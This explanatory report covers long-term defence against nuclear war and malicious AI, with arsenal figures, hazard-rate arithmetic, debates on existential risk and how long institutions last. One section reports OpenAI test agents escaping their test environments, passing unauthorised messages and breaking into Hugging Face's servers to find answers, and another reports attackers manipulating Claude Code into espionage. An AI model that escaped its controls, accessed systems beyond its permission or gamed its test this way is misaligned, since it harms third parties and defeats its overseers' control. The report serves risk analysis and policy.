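# Defending against malicious AI and catastrophic weapons across generations: how governance could keep pace with capability

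## The threats and the kinds of defence

Long-term defence against catastrophic weapons is the problem of protecting a society, for a century or more, from dangers that do not go away. The two main dangers are nuclear attack and the malicious use of capable AI systems. Most of the practical knowledge comes from arms control and computer security. Political theory is also relevant, because protection that has to work for generations needs institutions that outlive their founders, rules that keep up with the technology, and some check on the people who enforce those rules.

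Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills a large share of humanity or wrecks civilisation. Existential risk is the part of that risk from which humanity could never recover. A nuclear war that killed half the people alive would be catastrophic but not existential if the survivors could rebuild, even over centuries. Extinction and permanent collapse would be existential catastrophes, and so would a permanent worldwide tyranny, even if nobody died in setting it up. The risk of tyranny complicates any plan for defence, because a government strong enough to stop every attacker might also be strong enough to make itself impossible to remove.

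Harm on this scale could come about in three different ways. A person or group can misuse a technology by deliberately directing it to do damage. An AI system can attack someone without being told to, because it pursues its task in a way that its operators did not intend or had forbidden. And a state can use nuclear weapons, either deliberately or by mistake, for instance after a false alarm or after misreading the other side's intentions. A defence that works against one of these threats may be useless against another. The threat of punishment, for example, can deter a government or a criminal but has no direct effect on software, though it may make the company that runs the software more careful.

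### Nuclear arsenals in 2026

The standard public count of nuclear weapons comes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) lists nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Together they held an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, available for use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. The nine states had deployed about 4,012 warheads with missiles and aircraft, and kept between 2,100 and 2,200 on high alert, ready for launch at short notice. Russia and the United States hold about 83 per cent of the warheads in military stockpiles and nearly all of those on high alert.

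The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, attribute this entirely to Russia and the United States dismantling old ones. Meanwhile, the usable stockpile grew by roughly 130 warheads in a year and the deployed number by around 100, although part of that increase reflects a revised estimate of Russian forces rather than new weapons. China went from about 600 warheads to about 620. The United Kingdom has raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 to 260, and France's president ordered an increase in March 2026. Kristensen and Korda think that more warheads may soon enter the global inventory each year than leave it.

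The number of warheads is a poor guide to how likely they are to be used. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and the fighting stayed limited because both governments took steps to avoid escalation. SIPRI regards the risk of miscalculation as rising. One reason, according to its researcher Matt Korda, is that some nuclear-armed states are drifting towards authoritarian rule, so nobody can assume that their leaders will receive accurate information in a crisis. As far as outsiders can tell, AI plays a modest part so far. Militaries already use it in the systems that command and control nuclear forces. Kristensen and Korda report the current assumption that they use it mainly for support work such as maintenance and training, and not for launch decisions, though secrecy makes this hard to check.

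### AI attacks and tests up to December 2026

A well-documented case of misuse dates from September 2025, when Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, detected suspicious activity that turned out to be a spying operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) made the case public that November. The attackers had manipulated Claude Code, the company's programming tool, into doing much of the work. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), they targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and automated 80 to 90 per cent of the intrusion. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Both the attribution and the percentage come from Anthropic, and outsiders have little means of checking them. The operation counts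 as misuse because people directed it, however much of the work the software did.

A year later, governments were reporting such attacks on their own systems. ABC News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack, warns some services may go offline* (2026) describes AI-assisted breaches or disruptions at the Canadian government, Britain's welfare and pensions department and the European Commission, all within about six weeks. Canada did not link its case to the other two.

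The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had no human attacker. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to internal tests of how well OpenAI's models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents, meaning each had tools and worked through a long task by itself. The test set contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck, mostly on these unsolved tasks, got around the controls to reach the internet, shared what they learned, and from 11 July broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for answers. None of this raised their scores. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI's investigators connected it with their own agents on 20 July.

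OpenAI maintains that the models acted without malicious intent and only in pursuit of the test problem, as Fortune (2026) reports. This sets the case apart from misuse, because nobody behind the attack had a motive that a government could try to change. Someone may have been negligent, however. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing the company's technical report, says that OpenAI missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

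Incidents are a haphazard measure of capability because they depend on who tries what and who notices. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs controlled tests. One simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. In February 2026, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold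 growth in a year. Both models exceeded that trend.

The 32-step network was an easy target because nobody was defending it and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI built harder ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, covers a simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the designers spent five months on the network and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours the first time they used the model. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

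The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse to help with attacks, a set-up error started them further inside the network than the researchers intended, and again no human team was defending. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he also made a point that is more relevant to most organisations, which is that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports.

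Societies recover from stolen files and interrupted pension services, so none of this comes near a catastrophe. One way AI misuse could kill on a vast scale is by helping someone make a biological weapon, but the direct evidence for that is thinner. A randomised trial in 2025 compared 153 laboratory novices, some with AI help and some without, and found no significant difference on the main outcome. This counts against the claim that chatbots at the time could turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but their help may still have had a modest effect, which a trial of that size can miss.

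The larger difficulty is that the trial used models from mid-2025, and the Zero Energy results show that one generation's failure can be weak evidence about what the next can do. Cyber skill differs from laboratory skill, though, and a better model may do little for someone without hands-on laboratory experience. The question will stay open until someone repeats the trial with current models.

### Five kinds of defence

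Defences against both threats fall into five kinds, according to when they act. The earliest is restricting access, which keeps most actors from obtaining the dangerous capability. The bottleneck for nuclear weapons is fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that every bomb needs. This constraint is tight enough that Kristensen and Korda estimate arsenals partly from how much fissile material each state has produced. SIPRI estimates that North Korea, for example, has around 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more. An AI company restricts access by keeping a model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work) on computers the company controls, and by adding safeguards against harmful requests.

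If somebody has the capability anyway, deterrence may still persuade them not to use it. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike forces, which are weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could be used to retaliate. China appears to be strengthening its second-strike forces. American officials believe that one of its missile submarines may now carry nuclear warheads on near-continuous patrol. Deterring AI misuse depends on finding out who did it, because an attacker who expects to stay anonymous has little to fear. Anthropic named a culprit in 2025, which gave governments somebody to hold responsible, but Canada named nobody in November 2026.

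Detection means noticing an attack, or preparations for one, early enough to act. Nuclear-armed states use early-warning systems to spot missile launches. They have also learned about each other's forces more slowly, through official declarations. One source of such public data ended in February 2026, when New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons, expired. AI companies monitor what their models do and what users ask of them. Monitoring can fail even when someone has already seen the evidence. According to OpenAI, one of its teams had seen an agent leaving unauthorised messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what those messages meant.

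Withstanding an attack means limiting the damage and keeping essential functions running while it happens. Missile defence, the nuclear example, is expensive. Golden Dome, the system the Trump administration plans for the United States, has an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion, and a defender facing thousands of warheads could not count on stopping them all. Measures against AI-driven cyberattack are much cheaper. In Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh advised taking systems off the internet if they do not need it, fixing weaknesses within hours rather than days, and being able to isolate a compromised system while critical services continue. He conceded that none of this was new. Many organisations have known about these measures for years without adopting them.

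Recovery is the defence that remains once an attack has done damage. The ability to withstand an attack and recover from it is called resilience. After a nuclear war, recovery would mean feeding the survivors first, which requires food stocks and the means to restart farming and power supplies. After a cyberattack, it means restoring systems from tested backups. Canada's foreign ministry found a breach in its export-permit system on 25 November 2026 and had the system running again that Saturday. The European Commission had restored most of its affected applications about four weeks after it first detected an attack, going by the dates in ABC News.

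### Why neither threat ends

The nine nuclear-armed states could in principle dismantle all their warheads, but the knowledge of how to build them would remain. A state with reactors and factories could build new ones if it felt threatened. Keeping the world disarmed would therefore require inspections indefinitely.

AI capability spreads more easily than that, because a model is a file. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it, and no one can recall it. AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*, the institute thinks open-weight models may match the Zero Energy results in 2027. Even if that forecast is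 wrong by several years, it makes little difference to planning for a century. Restricting access to a model gains time, which is useful if somebody uses it to prepare the other defences.

A permanent danger could strike in any year, and small yearly chances add up. A defence that works well for a decade and then decays only postpones the problem, so three questions apply to every measure. Will it last? Treaties expire, agencies lose money and staff, and people stop testing backups. Will it stay current? AISI expected its hardest test to remain unbeaten for much longer than a single attempt, and legislatures write laws more slowly than engineers build tests. Who controls it? An authority able to inspect every laboratory and data centre would hold enormous power, and the people living under it would need a way to take that power back.

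## How yearly risk adds up over generations

The hazard rate of an event is the chance that it happens in a given year, provided it has not happened before. If the hazard rate of nuclear war is p in every year, the chance of getting through one year without a war is 1 − p. Getting through two years requires getting through each in turn, so the chances multiply to (1 − p)². Over T years, the chance of no war is (1 − p)^T.

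If the risk of war is 1% a year, the chance of avoiding it is about 90% over a decade, 78% over 25 years and 37% over a century. Someone who lives with this risk for ten years will most likely see no war and may conclude that there was little to fear, even though war is more likely than not over a century. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.1% raises the chance of avoiding war for a century to about 90%.

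Any constant yearly risk, however small, eventually brings the chance of having avoided the event close to zero. If the risk falls fast enough, that chance can level off well above zero. For example, if the yearly risk is 1% for the first 25 years, 0.5% for the next 25, and keeps halving every 25 years, the chance of never experiencing the event is about 61%.

| Hazard rate | No event in 25 years | In 100 years | In 1,000 years | Ever |
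|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 78% | 37% | under 0.01% | 0 |
| 0.1% every year | 98% | 90% | 37% | 0 |
| 1%, halving every 25 years | 78% | 62% | 61% | 61% |

The last row levels off because each period adds half as much risk as the one before. Twenty-five years at 1% add up to 0.25, the next 25 years add 0.125, and the total approaches 0.5 as the periods continue. When yearly risks are small, the chance of avoiding the event is close to e^(−X), where X is their sum and e is about 2.718. With a sum of 0.5, that chance is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. A constant yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to less than the falling risk for roughly the first 500 years, and to more after that.

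*Existential Risk and Growth*, by the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), defines cumulative risk as the sum of all future hazards and states that long-term survival is possible only if this sum is finite. The sum can be infinite even if the hazard falls towards zero. For example, if the hazard were 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the sum would grow without limit and the event would be certain to happen eventually. But the chance of getting through the first 1,000 years would still be about 93%. For anyone planning a century of defence, the total hazard over that century therefore matters more than whether the infinite sum converges.

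### Lasting dangers and one-time dangers

State risks last as long as a particular state of affairs does. Transition risks arise from a change, such as the introduction of a new technology, and end when the change is complete.

Nuclear arsenals pose a state risk, which is a risk that lasts as long as the situation that creates it. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* explains that the cumulative risk of nuclear use grows for as long as the weapons exist, even if the yearly risk stays low. Having survived the Cold War does not reduce the risk in the decades after it. The only ways to limit the total risk are to lower the yearly risk or eliminate the weapons.

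AI poses both kinds of risk. The danger that developers lose control of a new and much more capable system is mainly a transition risk, because they might learn to build such systems reliably and keep doing so. Misuse is mainly a state risk, because open-weight models stay in circulation and some people will always want to do damage. Better engineering might fix the fault behind the Hugging Face break-in, but some people in 2050 will still have the same motives as the 2025 spies. Each new generation of models can also bring a new transition risk, so a long series of them may be much like a permanent danger.

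Leaving a dangerous state sooner reduces a society's total risk, but hurrying through a transition may gain nothing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss a model by the economist Charles Jones in which developing each risky technology is like a round of Russian roulette. If the risk of each round does not depend on how quickly the rounds follow one another, speeding up only brings the catastrophe forward, while stopping altogether avoids the later rounds. A delay can also help if people use it to make the next round safer.

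### Estimates of the risk of nuclear war

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 110 nuclear specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Participants estimated the probability that nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median estimate was 5% among the specialists and 1% among the superforecasters. A sample of the American public gave 10%.

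A chance P over T years corresponds to a yearly rate p, where (1 − p)^T = 1 − P. The survey took place in 2024, so T is about 21 years, and the experts' 5% comes to about 0.24% a year. The table below lists yearly rates for the other groups and for some older forecasts that Williams and colleagues collected. It also includes an estimate from *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, for which the forecasting platform Metaculus recruited a team of its professional forecasters. The last column shows the total chance over a century if each yearly rate stayed constant.

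| Who answered | Event | Forecast | Per year | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts, 2024 | Over 10 million deaths before 2045 | 5% | 0.24% | 22% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | The same | 1% | 0.05% | 5% |
| US public, 2024 | The same | 10% | 0.5% | 39% |
| Security experts, 2005 | Any nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% | 89% |
| Experts on catastrophic risk, 2022 | A tenth of humanity killed by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% | 11% |
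| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 1.8% | 0.06% | 6% |
| Metaculus forecasters, 2022 | Full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 | 0.35% | 0.35% | 30% |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different events. A single bomb set off by terrorists would have counted in the 2005 estimate but probably not in the 2024 one. The Metaculus figure is for one year of acute crisis, although the forecasters thought the yearly risk during the Cold War had been similar. Most of the remaining estimates fall between 0.05% and 0.5% a year. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe within a century would be about 5% at the low end of that range and about 39% at the high end.

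Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, put the risk of full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years at around 3%, lower than most of these forecasts imply. They think it would be reckless to assume a risk below 1%, given the number of known accidents and false alarms and the chance that new technology will disrupt deterrence.

All of this evidence is weak, and the historical record can rule out little besides very high rates. The world has gone 81 years without a nuclear war since 1945. If the risk had been a constant 3% a year, the chance of such a run would have been about 8%, so a rate that high looks doubtful. The chance would have been 44% at 1% a year and 92% at 0.1%. The record therefore favours 0.1% over 1%, but only by about two to one.

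Expert judgement does not fill the gap. In March 2022 eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. The highest estimate was about four million times the lowest, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025). Taking the median of a large group hides such disagreement without resolving it. Williams and colleagues note that most evidence for forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within one to six months. Most of their participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few in East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where some of the wars in question might begin.

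The median expert in the survey thought that six policies together would halve the risk. These included a secure network for leaders to talk in a crisis, and reviews by each nuclear-armed state of how its weapons might go off by accident or mistake. Starting from the experts' 0.24% a year, halving the rate for a whole century would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from about 78% to 89%. If the policies lapsed after 25 years, the chance would be only 81%. Most of the benefit therefore depends on keeping the policies in place, but the experts doubted that governments would adopt them, giving the crisis network and the reviews a 15% chance each.

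### Whether the danger is temporary

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If the risk were the same in every century, humanity would have about a 16% chance of lasting ten centuries. Ord argues that humanity should aim for "existential security", meaning that existential risk is low and stays low. This requires both getting through one dangerous century and building institutions and habits that keep later risks small enough for their sum to stay finite.

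This goal makes sense only if such a condition is achievable. According to the time of perils hypothesis, it is, because risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the present period. The astronomer Carl Sagan made the idea famous, and the philosopher David Thorstad has shown how much depends on it. His argument in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. The model has four premises.

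1. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v.
2. The risk of existential catastrophe, r, is the same in every century.
3. An existential catastrophe means extinction, so nothing of value comes after it.
4. What people do now changes the risk in this century only.

Under these premises, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r, where v is the value of one century and r is the risk per century. The whole future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

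Suppose somebody reduces this century's risk, r, by a fraction f, such as a tenth. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for everything later, which adds up to v/r. Multiplying the two gives f × v, which doesn't depend on r. Cutting the risk from 20% to 18% is therefore worth as much as cutting it from 2% to 1.8%, and both gain a tenth of the value of one century. When risk is high, each percentage point is easier to remove, but the people saved this time will probably be lost a little later.

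Thorstad then relaxes the premises, and the later version of his paper, *High risk, low reward*, gives the numbers. If the value of each century grows linearly, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half a century like the present one when the risk is 20%, and 50 such centuries when it is 0.2%. Under this assumption, a higher estimate of the risk makes protection less valuable. Reducing the risk in every future century as well helps less than one might expect. At 20% per century, a permanent cut of a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century, and even a permanent cut of nine-tenths is worth only 45 centuries.

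The time of perils hypothesis changes the result if the perils are short and the safety afterwards is nearly complete. Thorstad assumes a 20% risk per century during the perils and again cuts this century's risk by a tenth. If the perils last two centuries, the cut is worth 16 centuries when the later risk is 0.1% per century, and 160 when it is 0.01%. If the perils last 20 centuries and the later risk is 0.1%, the cut is worth only 0.4 centuries, because humanity will probably not survive to reach the safer period. In his analogy, a person who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend has every reason to be careful, but someone who faces the same chance every day for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might prefer to enjoy the time left.

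The main question, then, is whether anything will make the risk fall soon and steeply. Thorstad considers several possible causes and finds each too weak. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, more patient and more united. But some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people, so uniting them with everyone else would multiply the population they care about by at most twenty, which falls far short of the reduction in risk the hypothesis needs. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks together at one in ten thousand per century, and an engineered disease could travel with the settlers. Thorstad leaves aside one proposal, in which AI helps to put all of humanity under a single authority able to manage the risks.

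These objections show that the hypothesis lacks good support, not that it is false. Thorstad argues only against the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more important than anything else. A tenth of the value of a century is still an enormous benefit by ordinary public policy standards. The argument also concerns only existential catastrophe, whereas most of the nuclear wars in the forecasts above would leave survivors.

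### Whether wealth brings safety

Economic growth is the most carefully studied way out of accumulating risk. Many societies polluted more as they began to grow richer, then less once they were rich enough to prioritize reducing pollution. Economists call this rise and fall an environmental Kuznets curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that existential risk could follow the same path.

In their model, technology grows by a fixed percentage each year and sets the maximum that society could consume. A planner decides how much of that potential consumption to give up for safety, for instance by banning dangerous products or paying for systems that detect new diseases. The hazard rate rises as technology improves and falls as society gives up more consumption for safety. By assumption, a society that kept its consumption fixed and spent all further growth on safety could lower the hazard rate.

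A poor society gains a great deal from consuming more, so the planner at first gives up no consumption to reduce the hazard, and the hazard rises. In a rich society, another car or holiday adds little to anyone's life, while life itself has become more valuable. The planner therefore gives up more and more consumption, and the hazard falls. Whether it falls fast enough depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks, which economists describe with a number, γ (gamma). In the model, humanity has some chance of surviving forever only if γ is greater than 1. The model uses 1.5, taken as a central estimate from the economic literature. At that value, once society is very rich, the hazard the planner tolerates halves each time consumption quadruples.

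Their worked example sets the present hazard at 0.1% a year. The hazard rises for about 25 years and then declines, and the chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. That figure illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast, since they chose some of the settings to make the curve easy to see. With these settings, the hazard falls by only about 0.4% a year in the long run, so it takes about 170 years to halve. Even if the model is right, growth may not make the coming century much safer.

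The model also implies that faster growth is usually safer in the long run, because it shortens the time spent at dangerous levels of technology and brings forward the wealth that pays for safety. In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero. Stopping growth would leave humanity with existing dangers, such as nuclear arsenals. But the argument assumes that protective technologies speed up along with dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if dangerous technology accelerates while safeguards keep their old pace, the chance of long-term survival can drop from a positive figure to zero. This is a serious qualification for AI, because the ability to attack and the rules against misuse can develop at very different speeds.

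*Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2* called the conclusions of Aschenbrenner's earlier draft "not very robust" because they rested on one simple equation for how risk arises. Thorstad considered the draft among the best arguments for a time of perils, but objected that it made consumption the source of danger, when the risks people worry about most come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since tied the hazard to technology, which they believe answers this objection. Thorstad's other objections are harder to answer with a better equation. Research meant for safety can create new dangers. For example, a system for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Safety also benefits everyone, so each country would rather let others pay for it.

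Rivalry makes this worse. In a 2019 forum discussion of the draft paper *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter who appears to be Carl Shulman argued that wealth is not the key variable, because governments spend money on war and dangerous technology out of fear of being conquered or left behind, and they can have that fear however rich they are. The later model still has a single planner and no rivals. The United States is far richer than it was in 1949 and still keeps thousands of warheads, which gives the objection some support. Wealth may make people willing to pay for safety, but they also need an agreement that stops their rivals from taking advantage when they do.

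### What the interests of people now alive can justify

Shulman and Thornley's case for protection does not depend on how this debate ends. They ask how much the American government should spend if it applies the same cost-benefit test to global catastrophes as to road safety. They count only events that kill at least 5 billion people. They take the risks over the next century from Ord's estimates: 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% risk of catastrophe. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is 1.85% per decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

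Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge that these would lower the decade's risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. If Americans died at the same rate as everyone else, this reduction would save about 181,500 lives on average in a US population of 330 million. The lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses to value small reductions in the risk of death is equivalent to $7 million per life saved, which puts the benefit at $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% a year, as though it all arrived at the end of the decade, the benefit is $646 billion.

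About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. The benefit to them alone is $517 billion, well above the cost. Under assumptions the authors find more realistic, including a reduction of 0.5 points and a lower discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

The weakest part of the case is the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it as a low bar because the measures would have to prevent a catastrophe in only one of every thousand worlds that resemble ours as far as we can tell, but nobody can test this. On their cautious figures the programme breaks even at about 0.06 points, so if the true reduction were half what they assume, the costs would exceed the benefits, though not on their more generous figures. The reduction would also be hard to achieve if the starting risk were much lower than Ord believes.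 At a tenth of his estimate, a cut of 0.1 points would mean removing more than half of the risk.

The case for spending on defence against nuclear attack and AI looks better when the costs are broken down. Most of the money would go to protection against pandemics, including a national system to look for new pathogens in waterways and sewage. The proposed budget includes at most $10 billion over the decade for nuclear measures and about the same for AI safety and governance. A programme of $20 billion would pay for itself if it cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.003 percentage points, or one chance in 30,000. An effect of that size is much easier to believe in, even though experts disagree about which nuclear policies would help.

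The argument supports large spending by any government that already uses cost-benefit analysis, whether or not the time of perils hypothesis is true. Even if the danger never ends, the people saved this decade still get to live their lives. Thorstad accepts that some measures may be worth their cost for this reason alone.

Shulman and Thornley reject policies that would demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation for tiny reductions in existential risk, partly because voters would remove a government that tried. Sealed refuges, built so that a few survivors could restart civilisation, fail a standard cost-benefit test because they would save hardly anyone now alive. Shulman and Thornley would fund them only as far as citizens are willing to pay out of concern for future people. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually. The pair's cost-benefit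 calculations count money and lives but not lost liberty, so they cannot by themselves justify intrusive surveillance or a world authority. They also cover only ten years, and protection for a century would require funding in ten successive decades, from governments that will mostly have seen no catastrophe and may question the spending.

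## How long treaties, agencies and constitutions last

A defence meant to work for a century needs institutions that last that long, or that pass their work on when they end. The legal text, the organisation that carries it out and the protective work can end at different times. In nuclear arms control, the text is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most states from acquiring nuclear weapons. The organisation is the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the work includes inspecting reactors and accounting for nuclear material. Safety depends on institutional durability, which means how long the work continues. Researchers have mostly measured how long texts and organisations last, because those usually have start and end dates.

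The formal end of an international organisation does not always coincide with the end of the cooperation it managed. In November 1936 Germany withdrew from the international commissions that governed shipping on the Elbe and the Oder. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2021) recounts in *What kills international organisations?* that the commissions never met again, although nobody formally dissolved them. By contrast, the treaty behind the European Coal and Steel Community expired in 2002, and its members went on cooperating inside the European Union.

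### Measuring a lifespan

The average age at which organisations end gives far too short a lifespan, because it leaves out every organisation that is still running. Suppose governments set up 100 organisations on the same day, and each has a 1% chance of ending in any year. After 25 years, about 22 will have ended, at an average age of about 12, but about half of the 100 will last 69 years or longer.

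Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study patients, corrects for this. For each age, researchers calculate the hazard rate, which is the share of organisations reaching that age that ended within the next year. The yearly chances of survival multiply, as with the risk of war. An organisation still running when the study closes counts as a survivor up to its current age and then drops out of the calculation. To compare different kinds of organisation, researchers often use a Cox model, which estimates how many times higher or lower the hazard rate is for organisations with a certain feature, such as a large staff.

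Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's records cover 561 intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815. Each had a founding charter or treaty, at least three member states, and a permanent staff or secretariat. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ended, at an average age of 23 years. About half of these ended within 20 years of their founding, and 22% within 10 years.

The 23-year figure leaves out the 343 organisations that were still running, so it is not a life expectancy. Of the 24 organisations founded before 1900, 11 were still operating in 2015. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) applied survival analysis to 150 organisations and found a median lifespan of about 65 years. Its sample was mostly random but deliberately included prominent bodies such as the United Nations and NATO, which probably raises the figure a little.

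In both sets of data, the risk of ending falls after about 30 years and levels off somewhere between 40 and 50. If some organisations are weak from the start and end early, those left at 50 will have a lower risk even if none of them has changed, so the fall doesn't prove that organisations grow stronger with age.

### Which organisations survive

Organisations tend to end in clusters. Only 5% of those in existence ended during the 1980s, compared with 19% in the 1910s, 25% in the 1930s, 29% in the 1940s and 18% in the 1990s. The four decades with higher rates were those of the world wars, the Great Depression and the collapse of the Soviet bloc. This timing is especially bad for a protective body, because its members need it most during an international crisis.

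Of the 47 organisations that existed when the First World War began, 31 survived it, and 14 of those were still running in 2015. The survivors had on average twice as many members as the organisations that ended. Many did technical work of little political importance, like the Universal Postal Union and the International Telecommunication Union. Over the whole two centuries, organisations with worldwide membership also ended less often than regional ones (28% against 41%). This may be because a war or slump in one region leaves a worldwide body with members elsewhere who still want its services. But a large membership may also result from success, since states join organisations that work and leave those that don't.

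Doing technical work protects an international body less if that work has military uses. A European conference on railway standards, founded in 1882, worked on matters such as letting one country's carriages run on another's lines. Armies also travelled by rail, and rivalry between France and Germany paralysed the conference after 1914, although it formally existed until 1938. An international body that set standards for testing AI systems could have the same problem, because some of the skills it measured would be useful to armies and spies.

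Security organisations have the highest risk of ending of any type. The difference between them and economic organisations is statistically significant if organisations replaced by a successor count as survivors, but it could be due to chance if they count as having ended. Technical organisations often end by merging with another organisation or being replaced by a new one, which continues their work. Security organisations more often dissolve or fall out of use without a successor, as the Warsaw Pact did in 1991.

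*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, examined 532 organisations and found that a withdrawal does not, on average, make an organisation more likely to end. States announced more than 400 withdrawals from international organisations between 1913 and 2022. The exit of a founding member does raise the risk. The exit of an economically powerful state is associated with longer survival, often because the organisation then reforms or the state comes back. But a nuclear or AI agreement that the most powerful state has left might last for decades without restraining the state that matters most.

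Domestic agencies are easier to close, because a single government can do it alone. Debre and Dijkstra cite research by the political scientist David Lewis, who found that an agency is more likely to end when its opponents gain power. Much of the protective work on AI, such as AISI's testing in Britain, currently depends on such agencies.

### Large staffs and organisations on paper

Debre and Dijkstra studied whether an organisation's design affects its survival. Of their 150 organisations, 89 were still running in 2014, 36 had ended outright, 16 had been replaced by successors, and 9 had been absorbed by existing organisations. A large staff was the clearest protection against ending outright. Organisations with more than 50 permanent employees had a yearly risk of ending outright roughly 77% to 90% lower than smaller ones, depending on which other factors the model included.

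Only four of the large organisations ceased to exist. Three of them, the League of Nations, the Rhineland Commission and Comecon (the Soviet-led economic bloc), ended after major political upheavals. The fourth, an intergovernmental bureau for computing, lost out to UNESCO in a fast-changing field.

A large staff can help an agency survive because officials have the time and contacts to fight for it. When the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency kept operating by persuading other governments to pledge more. Staff can also find compromises between quarrelling members, or new tasks when the old ones run out. Many people thought the International Monetary Fund had outlived its usefulness until the financial crisis of 2008 gave it plenty to do. A body that prevents nuclear war will have no such chance to prove its worth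 unless a war breaks out, though a near miss might have a similar effect.

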